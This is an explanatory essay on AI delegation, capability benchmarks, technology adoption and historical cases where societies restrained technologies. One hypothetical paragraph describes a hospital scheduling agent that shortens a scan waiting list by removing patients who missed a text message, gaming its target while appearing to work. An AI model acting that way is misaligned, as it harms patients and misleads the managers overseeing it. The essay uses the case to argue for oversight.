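# Relying on AI that outperforms people: adoption, delegation and the case for restraint

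## What it means to rely on, delegate to or restrain AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write software, answer graduate-level science questions and help read medical images, and on some of these tasks they do better than trained people. Because people have usually adopted tools that help them reach their goals, some conclude that people will, and should, hand over most of their work to AI systems that outperform them. Others want societies to hold back some of these systems, or slow the companies that build them, because the systems could cause serious harm that is hard to undo. Both sides use words such as "rely", "control" and "pause" loosely, which causes much of their disagreement.

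Relying on an AI system means acting on its output. Suppose a radiologist reads chest scans for signs of cancer, with an AI system as a second reader that at first only advises her. She thinks a scan is clear, but the system marks a small spot on the left lung. If she orders a follow-up because of the mark, she is relying on the system. If the spot turns out to be a harmless blood vessel, she has over-relied, which means following the system when it is wrong. If she dismisses the mark and the spot turns out to be a tumour, she has under-relied, which means rejecting the system when it is right. She cannot know which reading is right until a biopsy or a later scan, so a hospital can only judge how well its doctors rely on the system by looking at many patients.

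Now suppose the hospital changes the default. The system's reading goes into the patient's record unless the radiologist replaces it with her own, which is an override. Her powers are the same as before, but the effect of doing nothing is different. A busy radiologist used to mean a late reading, and now means that the machine's reading stands. (Whether overrides improve the results is a matter for experiments on human-AI teams.)

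In the last version, the system reads the scan, files the report and either books a biopsy or sends the all-clear, and nobody looks at the image. Delegation means handing a task or decision to a system so that it acts without a person deciding each step, and here the hospital has delegated the whole task. It had already delegated much of the task when it changed the default, because the system decided every case in which the radiologist did not intervene.

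*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On its account, achieving a goal takes a loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention. The advisory system helps with the sensing, the changed default moves most of the decision-making to the machine, and full delegation moves the intervention too. Under full delegation, the radiologist has lost control of the readings. The hospital may still control its goal of finding cancers early, because control exists at different levels and losing it at a lower level does not necessarily mean losing it at a higher one. But the hospital needs some way to learn how many cancers the system misses, and someone to take over if it has to switch the system off. Chin and colleagues also point out that people can lose control without any AI gaining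 it. This would happen if the system broke down after the last radiologist had left.

### Better than whom, and at what

Companies and commentators often describe the goal of AI development as artificial general intelligence. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* defines this as a hypothetical level at which automated systems outperform humans on most tasks. The definition doesn't specify which humans, or how to count tasks. A system could outperform people on most items in a list of occupational tasks and still do worse on the ones that take up most of the working day.

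The lowest standard for judging whether AI outperforms people is the average person. This may be the right standard for everyday chores such as filling in a form, but it is the wrong one for reading a medical scan, which hospitals leave to professionals. The next standard is a professional in the field. The highest is a professional with the usual tools, who can search the literature, ask a colleague and now also consult an AI system.

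Results differ greatly between these bars. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviews a test in which an AI system diagnosed 304 difficult published cases with 80 to 85.5% accuracy, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. But the physicians were generalists, and the researchers did not let them use search engines or consult colleagues. The cases were also extreme and outside the physicians' ordinary work, and the study came from the system's vendor. The evidence that AI outperforms experts is firmer for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Experts with or near a doctorate in the field scored 65% on it in late 2023, when the best model scored 39%, and models passed the experts within roughly a year. An independent audit later found that most of the questions in its hardest subset were valid.

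Work products are a harder test than exam questions. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, each requiring a deliverable such as a document. Professionals with an average of fourteen years' experience wrote the tasks and graded the answers blind. They rated the best 2025 model's output as good as or better than the human expert's in just under half of the comparisons. Models have since improved. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's own figures for GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November 2026, which scored 6.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor on an internal successor to GDPval. That gain doesn't show how the model compares with human professionals.

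The highest bar, that an AI system alone outperform a professional who uses the same system, also rises as models improve. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older one, Opus 4.6, achieved in eight. The pilot was small and covered only one task, and METR published it as an unpolished note, but it illustrates how a better model also makes the professional using it more capable. The system alone can meet this bar only if the professional's involvement makes the result worse.

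### Where systems stand at the end of 2026

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which expresses a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can do. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks and times them. It then runs each AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve for the chance of success against the time the humans took. If h is the human time at which the model succeeds half the time, the curve for a task of human length t has the form

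p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The value h is the 50% time horizon. It measures how hard a task the model can manage, and has nothing to do with how long the model can run on its own. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

The formula also shows why the choice of 50% matters so much. When b is 1, the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time is a quarter of h, close to the ratio that Margondai and colleagues cite from a reanalysis of METR's data. For 99% success, it would be about a hundredth of h, so a model with a 16-hour horizon would be that reliable only on tasks of about ten minutes. The ten-minute figure is an extrapolation. METR does not report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks. A hospital that wants to stop checking scans needs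 the 99% figure, or a stricter one, far more than the 50% figure.

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The model reached at least 16 hours, up from about 12 for Claude Opus 4.6, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a third-party summary. METR had already conceded in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that models had nearly saturated the task set. Once a model solves almost every task, too few failures remain to determine the task length at which it succeeds half the time. "At least 16 hours" is therefore a lower bound, and figures of 30 or 40 hours from this chart would not be reliable measurements.

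Below that ceiling, two recent reanalyses support the trend more than the exact values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time for horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves up or down by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold steps on the chart.

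The tasks are also cleaner than most work. They come with full instructions and an automatic test of success, and the people who were timed doing them were new to each project, as a freelancer would be. Data from inside the AI companies shows how results differ on their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November update, estimates that the company's agents (AI systems that carry out a task over many steps) completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Success depended heavily on the kind of work. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

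Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates the length of task that AI agents complete 80% of the time at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the agents' favour, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates derived from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap may arise because an expert who knows the project can work up to ten times faster than the newcomers METR timed, but that would still leave a factor of three or four. The chart-based estimates are also extrapolations, and staff may hand over harder work as the agents improve, which would hide progress. Even so, Naam's figures are a better guide than the chart to what a manager can leave unchecked today.

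Models fall short most clearly in judgment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's 20 November update to its evaluations, which added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review. But METR graded the newest models "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below" a year earlier, so this gap is closing. The research group Epoch AI tried six models, including two that top its general index of AI ability, on its own staff's tasks. None met the standard it sets for employees, Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. OpenAI's researchers also still rate themselves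 above the models at picking promising directions, according to a Russian-language report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), though one doubted that this would last.

AI is much further behind in physical work. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2026 success rate of 12% for robots doing real household tasks. As of late 2026, the claim that AI is "better than people at most tasks" is false if it covers all work, and unproven for professional work at a computer. AI does outperform people on many short, well-specified problems with checkable answers, and the number of such problems is growing quickly.

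### Three places to restrain AI, and three ways to do it

A society can restrain an AI system by limiting its development, release or use. A limit on development stops a company from training a model above some level of ability. A limit on release lets the company train and test the model but keeps it from customers. A limit on use leaves the model on the market but forbids particular applications or sets conditions on them, such as requiring a doctor to sign every scan report.

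The choice matters because each kind of limit misses something. METR's study of Anthropic in November 2026 found that the company's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, and METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. The Indian Express reports that the models behind it were unreleased ones used inside the company, so neither a limit on release nor a rule about hospitals would have covered them. Limits on use are also difficult because an authority has to enforce them wherever people use the model. This gets harder once a developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), since anyone can then copy it cheaply. But limits on use can be precise enough to keep a machine from sending patients home unseen while still letting it sort the queue.

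*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) proposes matching controls to the level of danger, with ordinary standards, audits and liability for most uses, and measures such as staged deployment and capability thresholds for extreme ones. A capability threshold is a measured level of ability beyond which a developer must add safeguards before continuing work. A chart that becomes unreliable above 16 hours therefore makes it harder to write such a threshold into a rule.

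Restraints also differ in how they affect the timing of AI development. A pause is a temporary stop to a stated activity, such as training models above a given capability. A slowdown deliberately reduces the pace of development without stopping it. A permanent limit has no planned end. Epoch AI's index of model ability has lately risen by about 14 points a year. If a dangerous ability were 28 points ahead, AI would reach it in two years at that pace. A one-year pause would extend that to three years, provided that companies did not use the year to stockpile chips and ideas and then catch up. Halving the pace would extend it to four years. A permanent limit set below the 28 points would prevent AI from reaching that ability for as long as the limit held.

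Whether a pause or slowdown is worthwhile depends on what people do with the added time, so the condition for ending a pause matters as much as its start. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by thezvi, reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano has called for a pause until alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) and security are in much better shape. Because that pause would end when a result is achieved rather than on a set date, it would in effect be permanent if the result never came. The slowdown that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in 2026 is a milder request, and someone can consistently support it and oppose Christiano's.

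### Will people adopt it, and should they?

The argument that opened this section conflates whether people will adopt AI systems that outperform them with whether they should. The first question calls for a prediction, based on evidence about prices, habits, competition and the record of earlier tools, while the second calls for a judgment about benefits and harms, including harms to people who had no part in the decision. Even a prediction that is very likely to be right does not settle that judgment. The hospital may well let the system read scans alone because it is cheaper, but a patient cannot infer from this whether it misses more tumours.

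Whether people should delegate to AI also depends on who is deciding. A single hospital can be right to delegate scan reading, given what its competitors do, even though all hospitals together would be wrong to let the skill disappear. Predictions about whether people will adopt AI depend partly on judgments about whether they should, because those judgments shape the laws, professional rules and public refusals that help determine adoption. The argument that restraint is pointless because adoption is inevitable therefore assumes that restraint will fail, which is the point in dispute.

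## Why useful tools spread, and what that shows about AI

The case for taking up AI that outperforms people usually starts from history. People adopted the plough, the printing press and the phone, so they will adopt this too. As a list of premises, the argument runs:

1. People adopt tools that serve their goals.
2. AI systems that outperform people serve their goals.
3. So people will adopt those systems.
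4. So the sensible course is to ride the wave: to adopt early and steer, rather than hold back.

Reid Hoffman, an investor and co-founder of LinkedIn, comes close to holding all four. In a lecture at the London School of Economics, Hoffman (2024) described people as "Homo techne: humans as toolmakers and tool users". He said that societies that resist AI still adopt it, but later, and lose the chance to shape it early on. He leaves little room for refusing AI, though he says that "inevitability does not imply passivity".

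Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now runs Microsoft AI, makes the historical case more strongly and draws a different conclusion. In the opening of his book, which appears in Porchlight Books' *The Coming Wave* (2024), he writes that almost every foundational technology follows a "seemingly immutable law" of becoming cheaper and easier to use until it spreads everywhere. He adds that containing AI appears impossible, but he thinks people must try. *An excerpt from Mustafa Suleyman's The Coming Wave* (2025) defines containment as the ability to control, limit and if necessary close down a technology at any stage. Suleyman therefore accepts something like the first three steps, but treats the third as a danger to manage.

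### Four reasons tools spread

The simplest reason useful tools spread is that they benefit the people who use them. Someone who saves an hour a day with a tool will keep using it. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* reports a survey of small American businesses in which 72% of those using AI agreed that it made their work faster. But adoption depends on whether the tool benefits whoever decides to use it, who may not be the person working with it. *Yes, AI could steal your job*, a Financial Times column that ran in The Irish Times, describes professional translators who now mostly check and tidy machine translations, at twice the speed and half the price. They have lost the part of the job they enjoyed, and if they are paid by the word, their hourly pay is unchanged. The system serves the goals of the agencies that hire them, so Premise 2 is true of the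 agencies but doubtful for the translators.

The second reason is imitation. A new tool's value is uncertain, and a neighbour's decision to buy it is easily observed evidence that it works. The economist Edwin Mansfield tested a simple model of how firms copy one another against the spread of twelve innovations in four industries, and the model fitted the data well. Countries also influence one another. Muller and Peres report in *Innovation Diffusion* that countries which get a product later usually adopt it faster, partly because its acceptance elsewhere makes it seem less risky. A tool can therefore spread before its benefits are established, because buyers can see who else has bought it long before they can see whether the purchase was worthwhile.

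Competition between users is harsher because it pushes even reluctant users to adopt. Suppose two translation agencies each charge 10 cents a word and have costs of 8 cents. An AI system cuts the cost to 4 cents. The first agency to adopt it can charge 7 cents and earn more per word, while the other would lose money at that price. So the second agency adopts it too, and they undercut each other until the price falls to, say, 5 cents. Each now earns 1 cent a word instead of 2. Their customers have gained, but unless sales double, the agencies are worse off than when neither used AI, and neither can afford to stop. Handloom weavers were in a similar position once power looms, by Hoffman's figures, made cloth 40 times faster than a skilled weaver could.

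Small businesses show signs of this pressure. Frequent AI users in the PYMNTS survey estimated that they save 16% of revenue by using AI in place of outside help, and lose 7% because their own customers do the same. Businesses with growing revenue were about twice as likely to use AI frequently as those with flat revenue, though the survey can't show that AI caused the growth. Businesses still have some room to refuse AI, since 23% said they had gained customers who specifically wanted a person to do the work.

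The last reason is lock-in, which occurs when leaving a technology is so hard that users stay even if they would not choose it afresh. In the 1980s, the economists W. Brian Arthur and Paul David traced it to increasing returns, which arise when a technology becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. Suppose hospitals choose between two scan-reading systems, A and B, one at a time in random order. Half prefer A by 10 points and half prefer B by 10 points. Each hospital that already uses a system adds one point to its value, because it trains staff whom others can hire and finds faults that the seller then fixes. At first every hospital picks its favourite. But if A happens to get more than 10 users ahead, even the hospitals that prefer B will choose A, and its lead will keep growing. B could as easily have won if the hospitals had chosen in a different order, and A could still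 win if B were somewhat better.

David's best-known example was the QWERTY keyboard. *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (Langrené, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces QWERTY to the 1870s, when its layout helped to prevent typewriter jams. The Dvorak layout of 1932 never displaced it, even after computers had removed that problem. Langrené and colleagues call Dvorak much the better design. Other economists, notably Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, have disputed that Dvorak is better, so the example is less secure than its fame suggests.

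Lock-in is a reason to expect that people will keep using AI once they have adopted it. But it also means that widespread use doesn't show that AI serves its users' goals better than the alternatives would. Lock-in is also hard to detect. Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026) reports a survey by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, in which 78% of small businesses using AI said that limiting their access would slow their growth. A business would say this whether it was locked in or simply found AI useful.

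### The Bass model and its missing ceiling

The standard mathematical account of how products spread is the Bass model, which the marketing scholar Frank Bass published in 1969. It combines private benefit and imitation in one equation:

dN/dt = (p + qN/M)(M − N)

Here N is the number of people or firms that have adopted the product by time t, and dN/dt is the number adopting per year. M is the number who will ever adopt, so M − N is the number who have yet to adopt. The coefficient of innovation, p, is the rate at which those remaining adopt without being influenced by earlier adopters. The coefficient of imitation, q, measures how much their adoption rate rises with the share that has already adopted, N/M.

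Researchers have fitted the model to hundreds of products. Hauser, Tellis and Griffin (2006), in *Research on Innovation*, put the average of p at about 0.03 and of q at about 0.4, though q varies a good deal. Suppose that 1,000 hospitals will eventually adopt an AI scan reader. With those averages, and in steps of one year, the first three years look like this:

| Year | Users at start (N) | Rate of adoption (p + qN/M) | Still to adopt (M − N) | New users |
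|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3.0% | 1,000 | 30 |
| 2 | 30 | 4.2% | 970 | 41 |
| 3 | 71 | 5.8% | 929 | 54 |

After three years, 125 hospitals use the reader. (Yearly steps understate the growth because new users also influence others within the year. The exact solution gives about 155.) Imitation accounts for none of the new users in the first year and nearly half in the third. The number of new users per year peaks at time ln(q/p)/(p + q), which is about six years here, and then falls as fewer hospitals remain to adopt the reader. A graph of total users over time therefore has the S shape that appears in many presentations about AI.

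The early part of such a curve doesn't prove that the rest will follow, because M is an input to the model. Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn (2007), in *The Bass Model*, define M as the number of customers "all of whom will eventually adopt the product", and recommend that forecasters find it by some other means, such as a survey of what people intend to buy. Someone who sets M to the number of hospitals in the country has assumed that every hospital will adopt the product before doing any calculation.

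Early data are also a poor guide to M. A second scan reader that only 400 hospitals will ever adopt, with p at 0.075 and q at 0.47, would gain 30, 41 and 52 users in its first three years, almost the same as the first. An observer in year three would see totals of 123 and 125 and couldn't tell which reader was heading for 400 users and which for 1,000. Real data are noisier. *Research on Innovation* notes that estimates from six years of data may differ greatly from estimates that use eight, and that fitting the model requires knowing when sales took off and when they slowed. By then, most of what people wanted to forecast has already happened. *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* likewise found that estimates for twelve innovations shift systematically as data from later years come in.

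The basic equation also has no term for users who give up the product. Langrené and colleagues describe a version that subtracts a fraction of current users in each period. If 10% of the hospitals using the reader stopped each year and became potential buyers again, adoption would level off at about 77% of M with the average coefficients. A law requiring a doctor to sign every report would make the reader less attractive, which would lower p, q or M.

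An S-curve does not show why people adopt a product. Van den Bulte and Stremersch (2003), in *Contagion and heterogeneity in new product diffusion*, point out that the same curve can arise without imitation. If the price falls steadily and buyers differ in what they will pay, few buy at first, many buy once the price reaches the middle of that range, and few are left to buy at the end. A single curve cannot distinguish the two explanations, so they compared curves across 28 countries. The ratio q/p, which determines the curve's shape, was higher where incomes were more unequal, which supports the price explanation. It also varied with national culture and was higher for products with competing standards, which points to imitation. The difference matters for AI because adoption driven by falling prices may stall if prices stop falling, whereas with imitation, new users can keep leading others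 to adopt.

### How fast AI is spreading

The most representative figures on AI use by American firms come from a regular US Census Bureau survey. The bureau changed its question in November 2025, so there are two series. Before then, it asked firms whether they had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". The share answering yes rose from 3.7% in autumn 2023 to 5.4% in February 2024, according to Fortune's *How many companies are using AI, really* (2024). The Federal Reserve (2026) reports that the share grew by 3.9 percentage points, or 68%, in the year before the change, which implies a rise from just under 6% to just under 10%.

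Under the new question, which covers AI "in any business function", about 18% of firms used AI at the end of 2025. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives a range of 17 to 20% from December to May. The writer Dror Poleg warns that the new definition explains why adoption appears to almost double within weeks if the two series are joined. On the new question, use reached 19.8% by 3 May 2026, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. It rose among firms with at least 20 employees and did not change significantly among smaller ones.

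Large firms are more likely to use AI, so the share of firms using it understates the share of people who work at such firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which draws on the same survey, found that the 18% of firms using AI around the turn of the year accounted for 32% of employment. But 57% of those firms used it in three or fewer business functions. Adoption is higher among individuals. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026) shows that between August 2024 and November 2025, use of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) rose from 33% to 41% for work and from 36% to 50% outside work.

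Other surveys put AI use among small businesses far higher, at 66% in the Chamber of Commerce survey, 74% in the PYMNTS one, and 86% in The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). The 86% figure comes from a Goldman Sachs survey of graduates of its own training programme, who are not a representative sample of American business. These surveys also tend to count looser kinds of use. Even in the Goldman Sachs sample, only 15% of businesses had fully integrated AI into their core operations.

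The amount people use AI has grown more slowly than the number who have tried it. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* cites a tracker in which 12.1% of working-age Americans used generative AI at work every day in August 2024, and 12.6% a year later. The article also estimates that employment-weighted use, as measured by the old Census question, had fallen by a percentage point to 11% in late 2025. Later Census figures make a decline look unlikely, but they don't show a surge either.

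There is even less evidence that AI benefits firms as a whole. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない* (2026) describes a survey, published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, of executives at about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Of these firms, 69% used AI, but 89% reported no effect on productivity over the previous three years. The executives used AI for about an hour and a half a week. They expected an average productivity gain of 1.4% over the next three years, with 60% expecting no gain. The survey ran from November 2025 to January 2026, so it doesn't cover the stronger models released since.

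All this supports the prediction that AI will spread, at least in the weak sense that many people and firms will use it for something. We can infer much less about how much they will delegate to it. A firm where someone asks a chatbot to polish an email counts as an adopter, and so does one that lets an AI system approve loans without review.

### How well the argument holds up

Suleyman's prediction rests on past successes. According to a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, he lists 24 earlier general-purpose technologies that spread across the world. This list can't show how often useful technologies spread, because it leaves out those that didn't, including ones that societies refused. Lilien and colleagues give the same warning about the Bass model: because past data describe successful innovations, forecasts for any new product come out too favourable.

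Defenders can reply that the failures are mostly minor variants of technologies that did spread. The Dvorak keyboard, for example, never caught on, though typing did. Good ideas also tend to find a second sponsor. Xerox built an early personal computer, the Alto, and never realised its commercial potential, but Apple turned the technology into the Macintosh. This reply is strong for AI in general, since some form of AI is already in wide use and few people expect it to vanish. It is weaker for particular uses, such as letting AI send patients home before a clinician has seen them, and most proposals for restraint concern particular uses. The argument is also partly circular. People call a technology "general-purpose" partly because it ended up in use almost everywhere, so a list of such technologies could hardly include one that failed to spread.

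Hoffman's example of a beneficial technology, the satellite navigation system GPS, also fits poorly with the idea that useful tools spread inevitably. The US military was running an early version for its own use by the end of the 1970s. In 1983, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, President Reagan promised to open the system to civilians, and President Clinton later gave them its full capabilities. Demand for GPS was enormous once civilians had it, but they got it because two presidents decided to give them access.

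The third premise is about what will happen, and the fourth is about what should happen. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who built one of the first chatbots in the 1960s, objected to a similar leap. According to the Irish Times column, researchers at Stanford proposed using a program like his to give psychotherapy to several hundred patients an hour. Weizenbaum replied that the limits of what computers should do "are ultimately statable only in terms of oughts", so more capable computers would not have changed his answer.

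Hoffman answers that advice has to start from what is achievable. If AI will arrive anyway, a society that resists it gets it late, in a form others have chosen, and goes without the benefits in the meantime. He also argues that pausing to avoid a risk is itself a risk, usually the greater one, and that releasing AI in small steps lets people correct mistakes while they are small. This is good advice for someone who can't change the outcome, such as a freelance translator, who won't stop machine translation by ignoring it. But it doesn't apply to a national government, a large hospital group or a profession that writes its own rules, because they can change the outcome. Correcting small mistakes also works only if the mistakes stay small and someone notices them.

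In practice, steering and restraint can be hard to tell apart. The same column describes a Swedish mine whose managers wanted to track every worker's position in real time. The miners feared surveillance, and the two sides agreed on tags that show where people are but identify them only in an emergency. Hoffman could fairly call this steering, but the miners could also call it a refusal, since they kept management from getting what it first asked for. His disagreement with advocates of restraint is therefore narrower than it sounds. It is about whether steering includes the power to say no, as Suleyman's definition of containment does.

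The remaining objection is that AI agents differ from earlier tools. A loom or a spreadsheet carries out steps that a person has fixed, so its owner can usually tell whether it is doing the job. An AI agent picks its own steps. Suppose a hospital tells an agent to shorten the waiting list for scans, and the agent removes every patient who failed to answer a text message. The list gets shorter, so the manager thinks the agent is working. People could mostly see when earlier tools had stopped being useful, and dropped them. They may not notice when an agent stops serving their goals, so the history behind the first premise is a weaker guide to agents. Adoption is no less likely as a result, and may be more likely, because a buyer who can't see the failures has no reason to stop using the agent.

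Defenders can point out that people have always delegated work to employees, lawyers and contractors who choose their own steps, and that contracts, audits and insurance developed to make this safe. This is the best of the replies because it identifies the kind of safeguards AI would need. But those safeguards rely on features that AI agents lack or have only in part. An employee can lose a job or a licence, and an employee's mistakes affect only that employee's cases, whereas a fault in a widely used system recurs wherever the system runs. According to the Irish Times column, this risk makes insurers nervous about covering fully autonomous scan readers. The column gives the insurers' caution as one reason there are more radiologists now than in 2016, when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training them. The other reasons are that radiologists do much more than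 read scans, and that demand for scans grows when they become cheaper.

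## Useful technologies that societies refused or delayed

Suleyman's list of technologies that spread leaves out those that societies refused. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists technologies that people held back over safety or ethical concerns, including nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food, human cloning and much medical research. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium kills about 500,000 people a year. Valuable ideas can also go unused when nobody opposes them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people think, and that slowing AI down would not be a radical step.

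The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* at AI Impacts, the research group that Grace co-founded, collects a narrower kind of case, in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it would harm others. The group has investigated three: nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet, for instance by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere) and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* values geoengineering at between $1 trillion and $10 trillion a year by mid-century, but it also lists eleven further cases that the group has not examined. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas lists about 160 candidates and says that many of them need much more analysis.

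In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), Maas argues that people underestimate how common restraint is because they remember the weapons that states built and forget the ones they only planned. The British politician Denis Healey made this kind of mistake in 1960, when he wrote that no country able to make atomic weapons had resisted doing so (Asterisk, *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*). By Maas's count, states have undertaken or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes, and abandoned most of them. Long lists of such cases can also make restraint seem more common than it is. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers who thought petrol cars more masculine, but poor batteries are a simpler explanation. Studying a few cases in detail is therefore more informative than counting many.

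### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and put the result, called recombinant DNA, into bacteria. Some feared that a bacterium carrying cancer-virus genes or antibiotic resistance would escape from a laboratory. In July 1974, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off the riskiest experiments. As far as anyone knows, they all did. The following February, about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work under safety measures matched to each experiment's risk, and to keep deferring the most dangerous experiments.

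The moratorium lasted about eight months and did little harm. Some experiments had to wait longer for secure laboratories, but the company Genentech was making human insulin in bacteria by 1978, and American regulators approved it for patients in 1982. Nobody inspected laboratories during the moratorium, but the few scientists who could do the work mostly knew one another and needed to publish their results to get credit. From 1976, the US National Institutes of Health made safety rules a condition of its grants and required institutions to set up committees to apply them. It relaxed the rules over the next few years, as the feared accidents did not happen.

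People who want AI researchers to restrain themselves often cite Asilomar as a precedent. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) cites an earlier study by Grace, which found that the biologists and AI researchers both faced novel risks that were hard to reason about. But Genentech was not founded until 1976, so the biologists decided to pause before anyone had much money at stake, and they expected to do the postponed experiments later. Although Asilomar is good evidence that a small profession can stop for a few months, it is therefore only weak evidence that an industry with large revenues can stop for years.

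### Cloning and heritable gene editing

Reproductive cloning would produce a child with the same genes as an existing person. It became a realistic prospect in 1997, when Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult cell. Most countries condemned and banned human cloning, and those bans have lasted more than twenty years. Countries gave up very little by banning it, and Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, a survey of attempts to control technology, attributes the bans' success simply to very low demand.

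Heritable gene editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way that the child can pass on, has a stronger medical case because it could spare families from inherited diseases. But most couples at risk can already have a clinic test their embryos and implant one without the disease. Refusing gene editing therefore mainly denies help to the few couples who can't have a healthy embryo that way, and forgoes any future enhancements. Grace considers human genetic modification a notable example of restraint because countries have barely pursued it, even though it might make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to hold back.

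Governments and medical regulators decided against using edited embryos for pregnancy, and they rely on ethics committees and licensed clinics to keep to the rules. The case of the Chinese scientist He Jiankui showed how weak these checks can be. In November 2018, a journalist and He Jiankui himself made public that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. He had used forged ethics documents. The girls' father had the virus, but clinics already had a safe way to prevent fathers from passing it on. A third edited child was born later. In December 2019, a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison. The rules failed to prevent the births, but the punishment showed other scientists that such work would end their careers.

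### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is the most informative case, because countries with access to the same technology made opposite choices. Jeffrey Heninger's *Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023) compares four of them. After the oil crisis of 1973, the French government committed to nuclear power without a public or parliamentary debate, and nuclear plants came to produce about 70% of France's electricity. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and Italy had closed all four of its plants by 1990. In Germany, local protests against one plant grew into a national movement. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Angela Merkel's government decided to close every reactor, and the last three shut down in April 2023.

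The United States almost stopped building nuclear reactors without ever deciding to. Its regulator kept tightening safety rules, sometimes while plants were under construction, and reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s. Only two reactors begun since 1978 have entered service. Accidents probably contributed, but it is unclear how much. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, cites an analysis that associates the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island with a 72% fall in reactor construction worldwide. However, AI Impacts reports that regulation and public opposition had been raising costs since about 1970.

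Heninger estimates what the United States gave up by supposing that a fifth of its electricity, about 800 million megawatt-hours a year, moved from coal to nuclear plants. If nuclear power cost $20 less per megawatt-hour, the saving would be

800 million × $20 = $16 billion a year

or about 4% of what Americans spend on electricity. Cleaner air would also prevent some 20,000 deaths a year. The $20 is the weak point. It assumes much cheaper construction, on the model of South Korea, where building a reactor costs about a quarter as much. If nuclear plants replaced natural gas instead of coal, the financial saving would almost vanish and the number of deaths prevented would fall to about 2,000. The German estimate needs less guesswork, since the closures actually happened. Closing half the country's reactors added $1.6 billion a year in operating costs, $1.8 billion in climate damage and 1,100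 deaths from air pollution. The benefit, in avoided waste and accident risk, came to $0.2 billion.

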